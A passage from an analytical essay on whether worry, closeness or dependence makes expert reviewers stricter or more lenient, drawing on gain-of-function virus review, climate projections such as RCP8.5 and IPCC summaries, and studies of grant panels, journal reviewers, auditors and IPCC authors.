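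Fear of a pandemic makes reviewers stricter if they think the research adds more pandemic risk than it removes, or if they expect it to bring other benefits, such as general knowledge, that don't grow with the harm a pandemic would do. Osterholm and Lipsitch were as worried about pandemics as Imperiale was, but they disagreed with the research's supporters about what the experiments would contribute and how likely they were to go wrong.

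Reviewers' commitment to the research mainly affects how they estimate its benefits. People who have spent their careers in a field tend to expect useful results from it, and in virology few facts can contradict them. The Columbia virologist Vincent Racaniello argued in 2014 that nobody can tell scientists what to work on, because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. That may be true, but it would justify almost any experiment. Estimates of the risk are also poor, but laboratories at least keep some records of infections, whereas nobody can count the pandemics that an experiment prevented.

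This explanation fits the vote of March 2012, when Imperiale found the public health argument persuasive, and the present debate, in which specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. It does not fit the 2016 review. In the emails that U.S. Right to Know quotes, nobody argues that the Wuhan experiments were worth some risk because they might help to prevent a pandemic. The reviewers discuss whether the pause applied, where the money was going and which approvals the laboratory needed, and they mostly accept Daszak's assurances about the risk. They were lenient because they trusted a low estimate of the risk, and reviewers with no interest in pandemics could have made the same mistake.

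## Whether worried climate scientists exaggerate or understate

Climate scientists don't approve or refuse anything, so they can't be lenient or severe in quite the way a reactor regulator or a virus reviewer can. For them, severity means overstating the danger of climate change relative to the evidence, and leniency means understating it. Their predictions are easier to check than the virus reviewers' were, because anyone can compare a 1990 forecast of temperature or sea level with later measurements.

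### The charge of alarmism

Climate scientists could exaggerate the danger, as critics charge, without conspiring or lying. Governments pay for climate research largely because they think the climate may become dangerous, and a scientist who finds a new danger gets more attention from reporters than one who finds nothing much. Scientists also constantly choose between defensible methods, and if they lean a little towards the more striking result each time, the published record will overstate the danger. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) cites versions of this accusation from as early as 1989, but argues against it.

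Critics often quote Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climatologist, who said that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. Brysse and colleagues print the whole passage, in which Schneider describes a "double ethical bind". Scientists had promised to tell the whole truth with all its caveats, but they also wanted to prevent a disaster, and for that they needed publicity, which is easier to get with dramatic claims. He said that each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." The short quotation misrepresents him, but the full passage still gives the critics some support, because in it a leading insider admits that the temptation to exaggerate was real.

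The IPCC's worst known mistake also overstated the danger. Its 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the world kept warming at the same rate. Glaciers that size could not melt so fast. The date came from a report by the campaigning group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article about one Indian glaciologist's views. Reviewers had queried the passage before publication, but the date stayed in. In late 2009, when a study for the Indian government cast doubt on such rapid melting, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC withdrew the date in January 2010.

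The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. In August 2010 its panel, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, judged the process successful overall. It recommended stronger editors who would make authors answer reviewers' comments, and a policy on conflicts of interest, which the IPCC didn't have. It also found that some vague statements in the policymakers' summary on impacts were rated high confidence with little evidence behind them. The Dutch environmental assessment agency checked the regional chapters of the same volume that year. It upheld their main conclusions but found that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects without telling readers.

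One wrong date in a volume of more than 900 pages is weak evidence of a general bias, and the date didn't appear in the summary for policymakers. It is more troubling that the error survived even though reviewers had warned about it and anyone could have looked up the source, and that Pachauri attacked the critics before checking. People probably look less hard at a mistake that agrees with their fears.

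### The highest emissions scenario

A more serious complaint is about the assumptions that go into climate models. To project warming, modellers have to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit, and they use a small set of shared scenarios for this. From 2011 the highest scenario was RCP8.5, which the IPCC projected in 2013 would lead to about 4.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by the end of the century. (The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the planet would be absorbing by 2100.) An updated version, SSP5-8.5, was the highest scenario in the IPCC's 2021 report.

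The people who chose the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 did not think it likely. It represented roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published at the time, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. But a sizeable share of studies on the effects of climate change used it, and researchers frequently called it "business as usual", the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reported in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (2019). In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Researchers also had a technical reason to prefer RCP8.5, because the effects of strong warming are easier to distinguish from natural variation.

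The scenario assumed that the world would burn about five times as much coal by 2100, and in 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether that much could be recovered. According to Reason's *Worst-Case 'Climate Porn' Is Counterproductive to Addressing Real Climate Change*, the climatologist Judith Curry had argued early on that researchers were misusing the scenario to paint "horrific visions of the future". By 2020 some mainstream scientists agreed about the misuse. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. The harshest criticism came from Pielke and Ritchie (2021), who in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* called the continuing misuse of scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity and said that science had failed to correct itself.

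The scenario also had defenders. Woodwell Climate's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* pointed out that emissions up to then had closely matched RCP8.5, and argued that it was the best guide to risks up to 2050. Emissions did roughly track it until the early 2010s, but then their growth flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle scenario. Researchers who wanted to know what extreme warming would do also had a good reason to model RCP8.5, provided they didn't present it as the forecast.

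The size of the exaggeration depends on which scenario should have been used instead. Hausfather, Peters and Forster put the average no-policy scenario at about 3.5°C by 2100 and present policies at about 2.8°C, which is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. They credit cheaper clean energy and government policy with roughly 0.7°C of the gap, though this is an informed guess because nobody can observe a world without climate policy. The other 1°C is how far RCP8.5, labelled "business as usual", exceeded even the no-policy warming that most energy modellers expected. *The battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, from the conservative American think tank AEI, disputes the idea that RCP8.5 was plausible until policy ruled it out. If that is right, the label was a bigger mistake than Hausfather, Peters and Forster allow.

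In 2026 ScenarioMIP, the group of researchers under the World Climate Research Programme that designs the shared scenarios, left SSP5-8.5 out of its new set. President Trump announced that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. He presumably meant the IPCC, which replied on 20 May that it does not run models or own any scenarios. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the ScenarioMIP work, told McSweeney and colleagues that the group had treated the IPCC's comments like those of any other reviewer.

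The group had begun at a meeting in Reading, England, in June 2023. It sent drafts to about 80 advisers and then to anyone who wanted to comment. In the final paper, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) explain that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 have become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends. They concede that plausibility is "a subjective judgment" and give no probabilities for their scenarios.

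They also gave up the lowest scenarios, because those assumed emissions cuts after 2020 that did not happen. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran both sets through one simple climate model. The old set gave 1.5 to 4.7°C of warming by 2100, and the new set gave 1.6 to 3.3°C. The new top scenario has about half the carbon dioxide emissions of the old top scenario between 2024 and 2100. Even so, WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still pass 4°C if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

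The misuse of RCP8.5 is the best evidence that climate scientists have exaggerated, because it affected many studies over about a decade and made the outcomes they projected look worse. It is weaker evidence that worry caused the exaggeration. Confusion between two fields explains fairly well how the mistake began. Worry may explain why it lasted, since many of the people who called the scenario "business as usual" would not have found it odd to treat an outcome they feared as normal. Anyone could have stopped using that label in 2017, although ScenarioMIP could not easily have acted before the current round of modelling began in 2023.

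### Reticence and "least drama"

Some climate scientists think their colleagues tend to understate the danger. In 2007 James Hansen, one of the best-known climate modellers, blamed "scientific reticence" for the failure to warn people that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might break up. He thought scientists preferred to make claims that nobody could show to be even slightly wrong. He later added that they feared raising a false alarm more than failing to warn of a real danger, because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner.

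Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and looked for it in past projections. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year, at least 65% faster. A later review by another group put the observed rise at 3.4 mm a year, about 80% above past projections. Temperature projections were more accurate, with the 0.33°C of warming in the 16 years after 1990 falling in the upper part of the projected range. No IPCC projection by then had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

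"Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" (2013) argues that climate scientists tend to understate, partly because of the norms of their profession. Scientists expect one another to be cool, restrained and sceptical, and they demand more evidence for a startling conclusion than for a dull one. Statistical convention has the same effect, because it guards mainly against seeing an effect that isn't there. Fear of attack also makes scientists more cautious. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The winter turned out warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". After the IPCC's 1995 report, the fossil fuel industry vilified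 Ben Santer, who had led the chapter that attributed warming to human activity.

Brysse and colleagues don't think politics is the main cause, because scientists outside the United States have had less political pressure to fear and the pattern seems to be older than that pressure. They compare it to the argument over whether a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs. Many geologists resisted that idea because it seemed too dramatic, even though no industry or party had a stake in it.

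Some scientists admitted in interviews to holding back. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". This is better evidence of understatement than a failed projection, which might be an honest mistake. But it is one man's recollection of what others thought, and scientists who believe they are being suitably cautious have no reason to ask themselves whether they understate.

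Hansen described a pressure opposite to the one on nuclear regulators. An official who fears blame for an accident will refuse designs that are probably safe, and in the earlier example the threshold for refusal fell to about 2%. Climate scientists who raise a false alarm are blamed personally, usually within months, but nobody blames a particular scientist for a danger that the field understated 20 years ago. If a false alarm hurt a scientist's reputation four times as much as a missed danger, a scientist who cared only about reputation would raise the alarm only when the danger was more than 80% likely. Regulators and climate scientists may be equally worried about the harm they study and still err in opposite directions, because their critics punish different mistakes.

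### How a committee arrives at a low number

The need to agree can also lower an estimate. In Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, some of the same researchers describe a group in which most members think the answer lies between 1 and 10 but a few think it could be as high as 100. The group reports 1 to 10 because everybody accepts that range, and it leaves out the possibility of 100 although nobody has disproved it. Reporting only what everybody accepts would also remove a minority's unusually low estimate, but it understates the danger in climate science because the long tail of unlikely outcomes is mostly on the high side.

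Their main example is the IPCC's 2007 report. If the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up, it could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. Satellites had recently shown parts of it changing much faster than computer models predicted, so the scientists writing the report no longer trusted the models. They considered publishing rough estimates from simpler methods, or presenting their figure as a probable minimum. Instead, they gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, which assumed the flow of ice into the sea would stay much as it was, and added a caveat explaining what they had left out. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

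Several of the authors later said this was the best judgment possible at the time. They may be right about the science, since the simpler methods had not yet been peer reviewed. But a planner who read 0.59 metres as the worst case would have built sea walls too low. The IPCC's 2021 range across its scenarios was 0.28 to 1.01 metres.

Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, does not believe that climate scientists are biased towards understatement. In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), he calls the examples "weak tea". He thinks IPCC authors preferred quantities they could calculate to those they could only describe, which is different from avoiding drama. Plenty of scientists do make dramatic predictions, he says, such as two who forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve. He and others criticised that forecast because it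 had no physical basis. He also points out that the theory is hard to refute, because a reticent scientist would deny being reticent.

A commenter signing as "stefan" replied that scientists who make dramatic predictions are exceptions and that their colleagues ridicule them for it. He agreed with most of the article but still thought that consensus drafting probably limits a report to what everyone involved will accept. Schmidt's own explanation leads to a similar result. If scientists leave out whatever they can't calculate, and the omissions are mostly dangers, they will understate the danger whether or not they are afraid of sounding dramatic.

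### How the old projections turned out

Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of reviews that used much of the same data over fairly short periods. They also noted that carbon dioxide emissions were following the highest scenarios of 1999, and said that this fitted the pattern of underestimation. Emissions then flattened and the highest scenarios turned out to be much too high, so the comparison they made in 2013 would have supported a charge of exaggeration by 2026.

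In 2019 Hausfather, Schmidt and two colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed temperatures. Ten matched, and 14 did after the researchers allowed for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming, mostly because it assumed more greenhouse gas than people emitted. This suggests that the models' physics was sound and that the forecasts erred mainly in predicting emissions, as they did again with RCP8.5.

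In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked a sea-level projection that the IPCC had made in the mid-1990s. The IPCC projected a rise of about 8 cm over 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9 cm. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated something else by about 1 cm. These errors partly cancelled out, which made the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

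Insiders have also corrected models that ran too hot. Before the IPCC's 2021 report, some of the newest models produced more warming than past temperatures could support. Instead of averaging all the models, as it had in earlier reports, the IPCC gave a lower range that agreed with the historical record. That choice is evidence that it was not trying to frighten the public.

On this evidence, worried scientists have forecast temperature well, but their forecasts of sea level rise have been too low because they underestimated ice-sheet loss. If they had inflated the warming rate to raise an alarm, the error would be visible after three or four decades.

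### From technical report to headline

Few people read the technical chapters of an IPCC report. The lead authors condense them into a Technical Summary, then work with member governments to produce a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) looked for changes of emphasis along the way. They used language models to match and score about 114,000 pairs of claims from all six major IPCC reports and ten American and British news outlets.

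Each pair consisted of a statement and its source. The models scored, on a scale from −2 to +2, whether the statement leaned towards the severe or the mild end of the source's range. They also scored whether it had dropped qualifications such as "likely" and whether it had picked out the worst emissions scenario. In an invented example, a writer who turns "between 0.28 and 1.01 metres" into "up to a metre" has moved towards the severe end without saying anything false.

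Roger Pielke, a political scientist and longtime critic of the IPCC, gives the effect sizes in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*. Summaries for Policymakers leaned towards the severe end by 4 to 13% of the maximum possible, with the peak in 2007, and news coverage added another 5 to 9%. If 13% means an average score of 0.26 out of 2, the 2007 shift was equivalent to 26 claims in every 100 moving one step up the scale, and the smallest shift was equivalent to 8 in 100. Most of the shift came from stressing the larger numbers within a range, and almost none from picking the worst scenario. Pielke objects that the top of the range often comes from the extreme scenario, so the method hides some of the effect.

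The work is a preprint, and Pielke noted that its data files were not yet public. Ratings by language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all showed a shift in the same direction, although Google's model gave lower scores. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would be, because they were probably all trained on much of the same writing about climate change. In 2010 the Dutch agency's human reviewers had noticed a similar emphasis on harm, which makes the finding more believable.

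The result does not refute the claim that scientists play down the danger, though Pielke thinks it "comprehensively refutes" it. Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with the technical text, whereas Brysse and colleagues compared projections with the real climate. If a technical report puts a figure 40% too low and the summary raises it by 10%, the summary exaggerates its source and still understates the danger. The 2007 report shows how this could happen. Its policymaker summary leaned most strongly towards severity of the six, but its sea-level range left out the ice that worried Hansen.

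The scientists' worry can't explain the difference between the technical text and the summary, because many of the same people write both. A summary has room for only a few numbers, and people who have to plan for floods usually want to hear about the bad ones, so governments may even ask for some leaning in that direction. Governments also approve the summary sentence by sentence in a meeting with the scientists, a process that *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) argues that authors who share a nationality with a government can tilt the result.

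Many people expect government vetting to make the summary milder. LSE's *The Daily Mail is still promoting climate change denial* argues that the summary may be conservative because governments of countries that produce fossil fuels vet every word, and that some of them had statements removed or altered. Particular sentences can be conservative even if the summary as a whole leans the other way.

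Claims change more, and less carefully, once they leave the IPCC's control. *Communications* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes how campaigners turned one paragraph of a 2018 special report into the claim that only 12 years remained to prevent dangerous climate change. Galiani and colleagues found similar shifts in left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. By Pielke's account, the *Guardian* amplified claims the most, the *Wall Street Journal* was the most likely to tone them down, and Fox News stayed closest to the source.

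Newspapers and broadcasters can also exaggerate in ways that reassure. *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, from Media Matters, a partisan group that monitors conservative outlets, quotes Fox hosts who took the end of the SSP5-8.5 scenario to mean that the United Nations had withdrawn all its dire predictions. Readers who know climate science only from the press have reason to suspect exaggeration, but they would be wrong to assume that the scientists' projections are equally exaggerated.

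### The Energy Department's chosen critics

If worried insiders exaggerate, one remedy is to have people who aren't worried review the evidence. The US government tried this in 2025. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had run a fracking company, picked five critics of mainstream climate science to write a review. They were the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin, the economist Ross McKitrick, and Judith Curry, an early critic of RCP8.5. They wrote a draft in about two months, and the energy department published it on 29 July. The same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited the draft in proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

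The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that the warming would probably do less economic harm than people commonly believe, that American records show no long-term increase in most kinds of extreme weather, and that extreme scenarios had distorted research. The last point was sound, and ScenarioMIP made a similar judgment within a year.

More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, answered with a review of over 400 pages that accused the five of choosing evidence selectively and misreading the literature. These scientists were defending their own field, so it is fair to discount their criticism somewhat, but several of their complaints are easy to check. Hausfather objected that the five had used one chart from his 2019 paper on old projections to show that modellers had overestimated carbon dioxide, but had left out the paper's main result,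 that the models predicted warming well. In September the National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence separately and concluded that the harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute".

The report also led to a lawsuit. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires panels that advise the US government to have a fair balance of views and to meet in public. Wright's group had met in private, and all its members were critics of mainstream climate science. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August, and Wright disbanded the group in September. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled that the department had broken the Act. The Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding the next month on legal grounds and said it had not relied on the report.

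The experiment was a poor test of outsiders in general, because Wright chose these five for their known opinions, and three of them had spent their careers in atmospheric science. A panel chosen for its doubts is as likely to be biased as one chosen for its fears. This panel's work was also subject to less correction than the IPCC's, whose drafts go through several rounds of open review. The department released its draft to the public only after the agency had begun to use it.

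Critics of the consensus had already shown a better way to change scientists' minds. In 2017, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published a specific claim about coal. Other researchers tested it, and within nine years the people in charge of the scenarios had dropped the one that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticized. The process was slow, but it worked on colleagues who did not want to look complacent about climate change, because anyone could compare the amount of coal burned in the scenario with the amount in the ground.

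## Whether belief, personal ties or dependence changes a reviewer's verdict

The NIH staff who cleared the Wuhan experiments in 2016 trusted the applicant's reputation, relied on him for facts and worked for the institute that had chosen his project. Their emails can't show which of these made them lenient. Researchers who study grant panels, scientific journals, auditors and the IPCC have hundreds or thousands of verdicts to compare, and in a few cases could assign reviewers at random. Their results seem to conflict at first, because reviewers favour people they know but mark down work in their own specialty.

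Separating four meanings of "close" resolves part of the conflict. A reviewer may work on the same topic as the applicant, know the applicant personally or through colleagues, identify with the organisation under review (feel its successes and failures as their own), or depend on that organisation. A retired engineer who inspects a stranger's reactor, for example, is close to it only in topic.

### Work near the reviewer's own

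The best evidence on whether a reviewer's closeness to the topic changes the verdict comes from an experiment by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, in a grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases at an American medical school. They removed the names from 150 short proposals and gave each of 142 researchers 15 of them, chosen at random, to score from 1 to 10. Roughly a third of the researchers had published on these diseases, a third had only worked with someone who had, and a third had no link to the subject. For a finer measure of closeness, the team compared each proposal's keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications.

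The reviewers closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those furthest away. The average score was 5.7. The gap was 0.86 points in the strictest comparison, which allowed for differences between proposals and for some reviewers being harsher than others. Nearly all reviewers showed the pattern, whatever their seniority or sex. If the school had ranked the proposals by the closest reviewers' scores alone, the average proposal would have moved 32 places out of 150.

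Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists are harsher because they notice more faults. Specialists might also be harsh because they don't want competitors to win money. But rivals should be hardest on very original proposals close to their own field, and the data showed no such pattern. That makes rivalry less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a mild rivalry that fades gradually with distance would produce much the same scores. Nobody knew how good the proposals were, so the specialists may have been too harsh or the others too generous. All 142 reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, so the results may not apply to a panel that includes lawyers or members of the public.

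Proposals with the most unusual combinations of keywords also scored lower, no matter who judged them. This finding is weaker because it rests on statistical adjustments instead of random assignment. If it is right, experts may be stricter with unfamiliar ideas than with familiar ones. That would fit the complaint that the NRC is harder on new reactor designs than on plants that already run, though the NRC's incentives could also explain such a difference.

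Outside experiments, reviewers usually discuss their views with each other. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes trials in which 369 reviewers from seven universities made 760 evaluations of 97 projects and saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing a lower one than to raise it after seeing a higher one. Whether the other reviewers came from a similar specialty made no measurable difference. One reviewer who raises doubts early might therefore make a whole panel stricter. In the 2016 NIH emails, the doubts came late, after the permissive reading.

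### Knowing the author

When reviewers can see the names, familiarity tends to help the applicant. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) examined the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers whether the science is valid, not whether it is important, and has room for every valid paper, so reviewers have little need to help a friend win a place. The team counted the steps between each reviewer and a paper's nearest author in a co-authorship network. A former co-author was one step away, a co-author's co-author two, and anyone further away counted as three.

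The team scored reviewers' recommendations from 1 to 4: rejection, major revision, minor revision and acceptance. Among reviewers of the same paper, each step closer to the paper's authors added about 0.11 points. The predicted chance of recommending rejection was 7.1% for a former co-author and 20.4% for the most distant reviewers.

Teplitskiy and colleagues attribute the higher scores that reviewers give close colleagues less to favouritism than to a common "school of thought". They conclude that scientists linked through joint papers often share assumptions about what counts as good evidence. Even a co-author's co-author, who has little to gain from a kind review, scored papers about 0.09 points higher than more distant reviewers did. Barring co-authors from reviewing would leave the bias from shared assumptions in place, so a panel would have to include people from rival schools to offset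 it.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that shared belief makes reviewers more lenient, but the evidence is not very strong. Former co-authors gave scores 0.23 points higher than the most distant reviewers did, and 0.14 points higher than reviewers who had only a co-author in common with the author, so most of the bonus went to people the reviewer had worked with. Authors could also suggest reviewers at the time, and they had suggested more than half of the former co-authors who reviewed them, presumably choosing colleagues who already liked their work.

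The study has no separate measure of quality, so it can't show whether friends were too kind or strangers too harsh. Ties to the author shifted the average verdict but explained less than 1% of the variation between reviewers of the same paper, so knowing about a tie does little to explain why a particular reviewer said yes. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

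### Biased and better informed

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure both the harm and the benefit of reviewers' closeness to applicants, using the panels of scientists that judge NIH grant applications. She counted how many panel members had cited an applicant's earlier work, as a sign that they worked in the same area. Panels have permanent and temporary members, and she compared applicants cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent ones. The paper's online appendix checks that such applicants were of similar quality. If those cited by more permanent members still did better, and permanent members have more say, the extra success came from influence and not merit. According to Teplitskiy and colleagues, each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of a grant by 2.2%.

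Li also found that reviewers knew more about the quality of projects in their own area. Boudreau and colleagues report that the panels' decisions on applicants with such ties matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely than their other decisions. Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, meaning they were at least as large, and that replacing insiders with impartial reviewers could lower the quality of the research that NIH funds. Her evidence for good judgment has a weakness, though, because scientists in one circle cite one another, so a panel that favours its own circle will look as if it picked influential work.

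The result fits the earlier distinction between how well reviewers tell things apart and how readily they refuse. Suppose again that 10 of 100 designs are unsafe. A well-informed insider who trusts the applicants approves 4 of the unsafe designs and refuses 3 safe ones. An impartial outsider approves 3 unsafe designs and refuses 28 safe ones. The insider has a d′ of about 2.1 and the outsider about 1.0, so the insider is much better at telling safe designs from unsafe ones, despite being lenient. If a wrong approval is 9 times as bad as a needless refusal, the insider causes 39 units of harm (4 × 9 + 3) and the outsider causes 55 (3 × 9 + 28).

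The insider approves one more unsafe design than the outsider and refuses 25 fewer safe ones, so the insider does more harm if a wrong approval is more than 25 times as bad as a needless refusal. At NIH the two mistakes are about equally bad, because a bad grant wastes money that could have gone to a better project. Wrongly approving a virus experiment, however, might start a pandemic. Li's conclusion that the benefit of expertise outweighs the bias may therefore hold for research grants but not for overseers who guard against catastrophes.

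Bias also does harm that a study of submitted applications can't detect. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might avoid a field that looks like an old boys' club. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love reports that Li also said researchers who expect a biased panel may put less effort into their work and their applications. If outsiders stop applying, nobody can check whether reviewers treat them worse.

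### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Auditors check a company's accounts for the sake of investors, but the company pays them and they often work with its staff for years. This makes them useful for studying identification and dependence, which couldn't be studied in Boudreau and colleagues' anonymous competition. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, used the responses of 252 practising auditors to measure how strongly each one identified with a client. Those who identified more were more likely to give way to the client's preferred position. Experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their own profession were less likely to do so. Bamber and Iyer don't recommend keeping auditors ignorant of their clients, because auditors need to know a business to audit it well.

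Their result suggests that pride in being an auditor can protect against loyalty to a client, which would be good news for any overseer with a strong professional culture. But Öhman and Svanberg later found, in the Swedish report *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers oberoende?* (2015), that auditors who identified more with their clients were likelier to accept the clients' accounts and to cut corners in the audit. Identifying with the profession's core values did not seem to prevent this. Bauer, in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, raises a possible reason for the difference. According to social identity theory, a professional identity only helps if it is at the front of a person's mind when they decide.

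Identification with a client is also easy to confuse with other kinds of loyalty. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that identifying with a client and being committed to it are separate attitudes with opposite effects on an auditor's objectivity. A survey that mixed them could find no effect. Bamber and Iyer's evidence is also correlational, so some auditors may have come to identify with a client because they had been agreeing with it for years.

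Few of these auditors are likely to think they are biased. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that audit failures very rarely come from deliberate collusion, and that an honest auditor cannot psychologically stay objective while the usual relationship with the client lasts. In later experiments on a similar idea, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman found that people affiliated with one side favoured it even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants' private judgments leaned the same way as their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said. Years with a client create a stronger tie than an affiliation made for an experiment, but real auditors also risk losing their licence and reputation.

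If the bias is sincere, neither instructions to be honest nor an oath of independence will remove it. But calling independence "psychologically impossible" is too strong. Experienced auditors in Bamber and Iyer's sample gave in less than others, and some companies do receive bad audit reports.

Open pressure can have the opposite effect. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes experiments with German auditors, co-led by the accounting researcher Steven Salterio, and a new analysis of an American experiment from 2003. The more pressure the auditors perceived from a client, the less willing they were to accept its aggressive accounting policy. Auditors with more affinity for the client's interests were also more sensitive to pressure. People may resist a demand they recognise and still be swayed by goodwill. But no money was at stake in the experiments. By Victor Gilinsky's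 account, the NRC's chair recognised Senator Domenici's threat to her budget and still gave way to it.

### Scientists and their own governments

The political scientists Crippa and Bayer looked for a milder kind of dependence in the IPCC. Governments influence research budgets and public appointments, so a scientist who writes for the IPCC has some reason to please the government of the country where they work. Crippa and Bayer took 3,646 government comments on the draft summary of the 2022 report on cutting emissions. Their assistants compared drafts to see whether the authors had changed the text in response. For each comment, they then calculated what share of the authors responsible for the passage it addressed worked in the country that sent the comment.

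When no academic on the author team worked in a government's country, the predicted chance that the authors would accept that government's comment was 43%. When about a third did, the chance was 63%. The chance that a comment led the authors to delete something rose from 4% to 8%. Differences in governments' average success can't explain this, because Crippa and Bayer compared each government's success on different passages. They also found no sign that governments commented more on passages their own scientists had written.

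The comparison doesn't rule out differences in expertise between subjects. A country with many wind power specialists will probably have more authors on the energy chapter and send better comments about wind. The method adjusts for countries that write good comments on everything, but not for those that write especially good comments on their best subject. Crippa and Bayer controlled for a comment's length, readability and technical vocabulary, but none of these shows whether a comment was right. Shared knowledge may therefore account for some of the 20 points they attribute to careers.

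Crippa and Bayer's evidence about careers comes from a survey of 225 IPCC authors. Two-thirds said the reports influence national research strategies and funding, and about a quarter had hoped taking part would help them get future academic or political posts. Crippa and Bayer doubt that governments put direct pressure on authors, because authors employed in ministries, companies and other non-research bodies did not clearly favour their home country. But each extra percentage point of home authors raised the acceptance rate by 0.7 points for academics and by 0.5 for the others. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out either zero or 0.7, so the data can't show that the two groups behave differently.

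An experiment in the same survey found no favouritism. Crippa and Bayer gave 167 authors made-up passages with made-up government comments, which they randomly attributed to the author's own country or another one. Academics accepted comments from their own country about as often as comments from other countries. The 19 authors who weren't researchers were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to accept a comment from their own country. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, and Crippa and Bayer estimate that they needed about 400 people.

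They suggest that authors behave differently when somebody can trace a decision to one person. In the real process a team decides together and can justify its decision with a thousand-page report, but in the experiment each author decided alone. The explanation is plausible, though they thought of it after seeing the results. If it is right, naming the people responsible for a verdict should reduce favouritism, and the health department was wrong to keep the names of the P3CO panel secret.

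### Why the results differ

Boudreau and colleagues removed names and kept reviewers apart, so topic was almost the only kind of closeness left, and the specialists were harsh. The reviewers in Li's and Teplitskiy's data knew whose work they had, and closeness helped the applicant. Boudreau and colleagues mention the named applicants and open discussions at NIH as possible reasons for the difference. The studies also measure closeness differently. Li uses citations, which probably include some approval because people usually cite work they find useful. Boudreau and colleagues use keywords, which two scientists can share even if they think little of each other's work.

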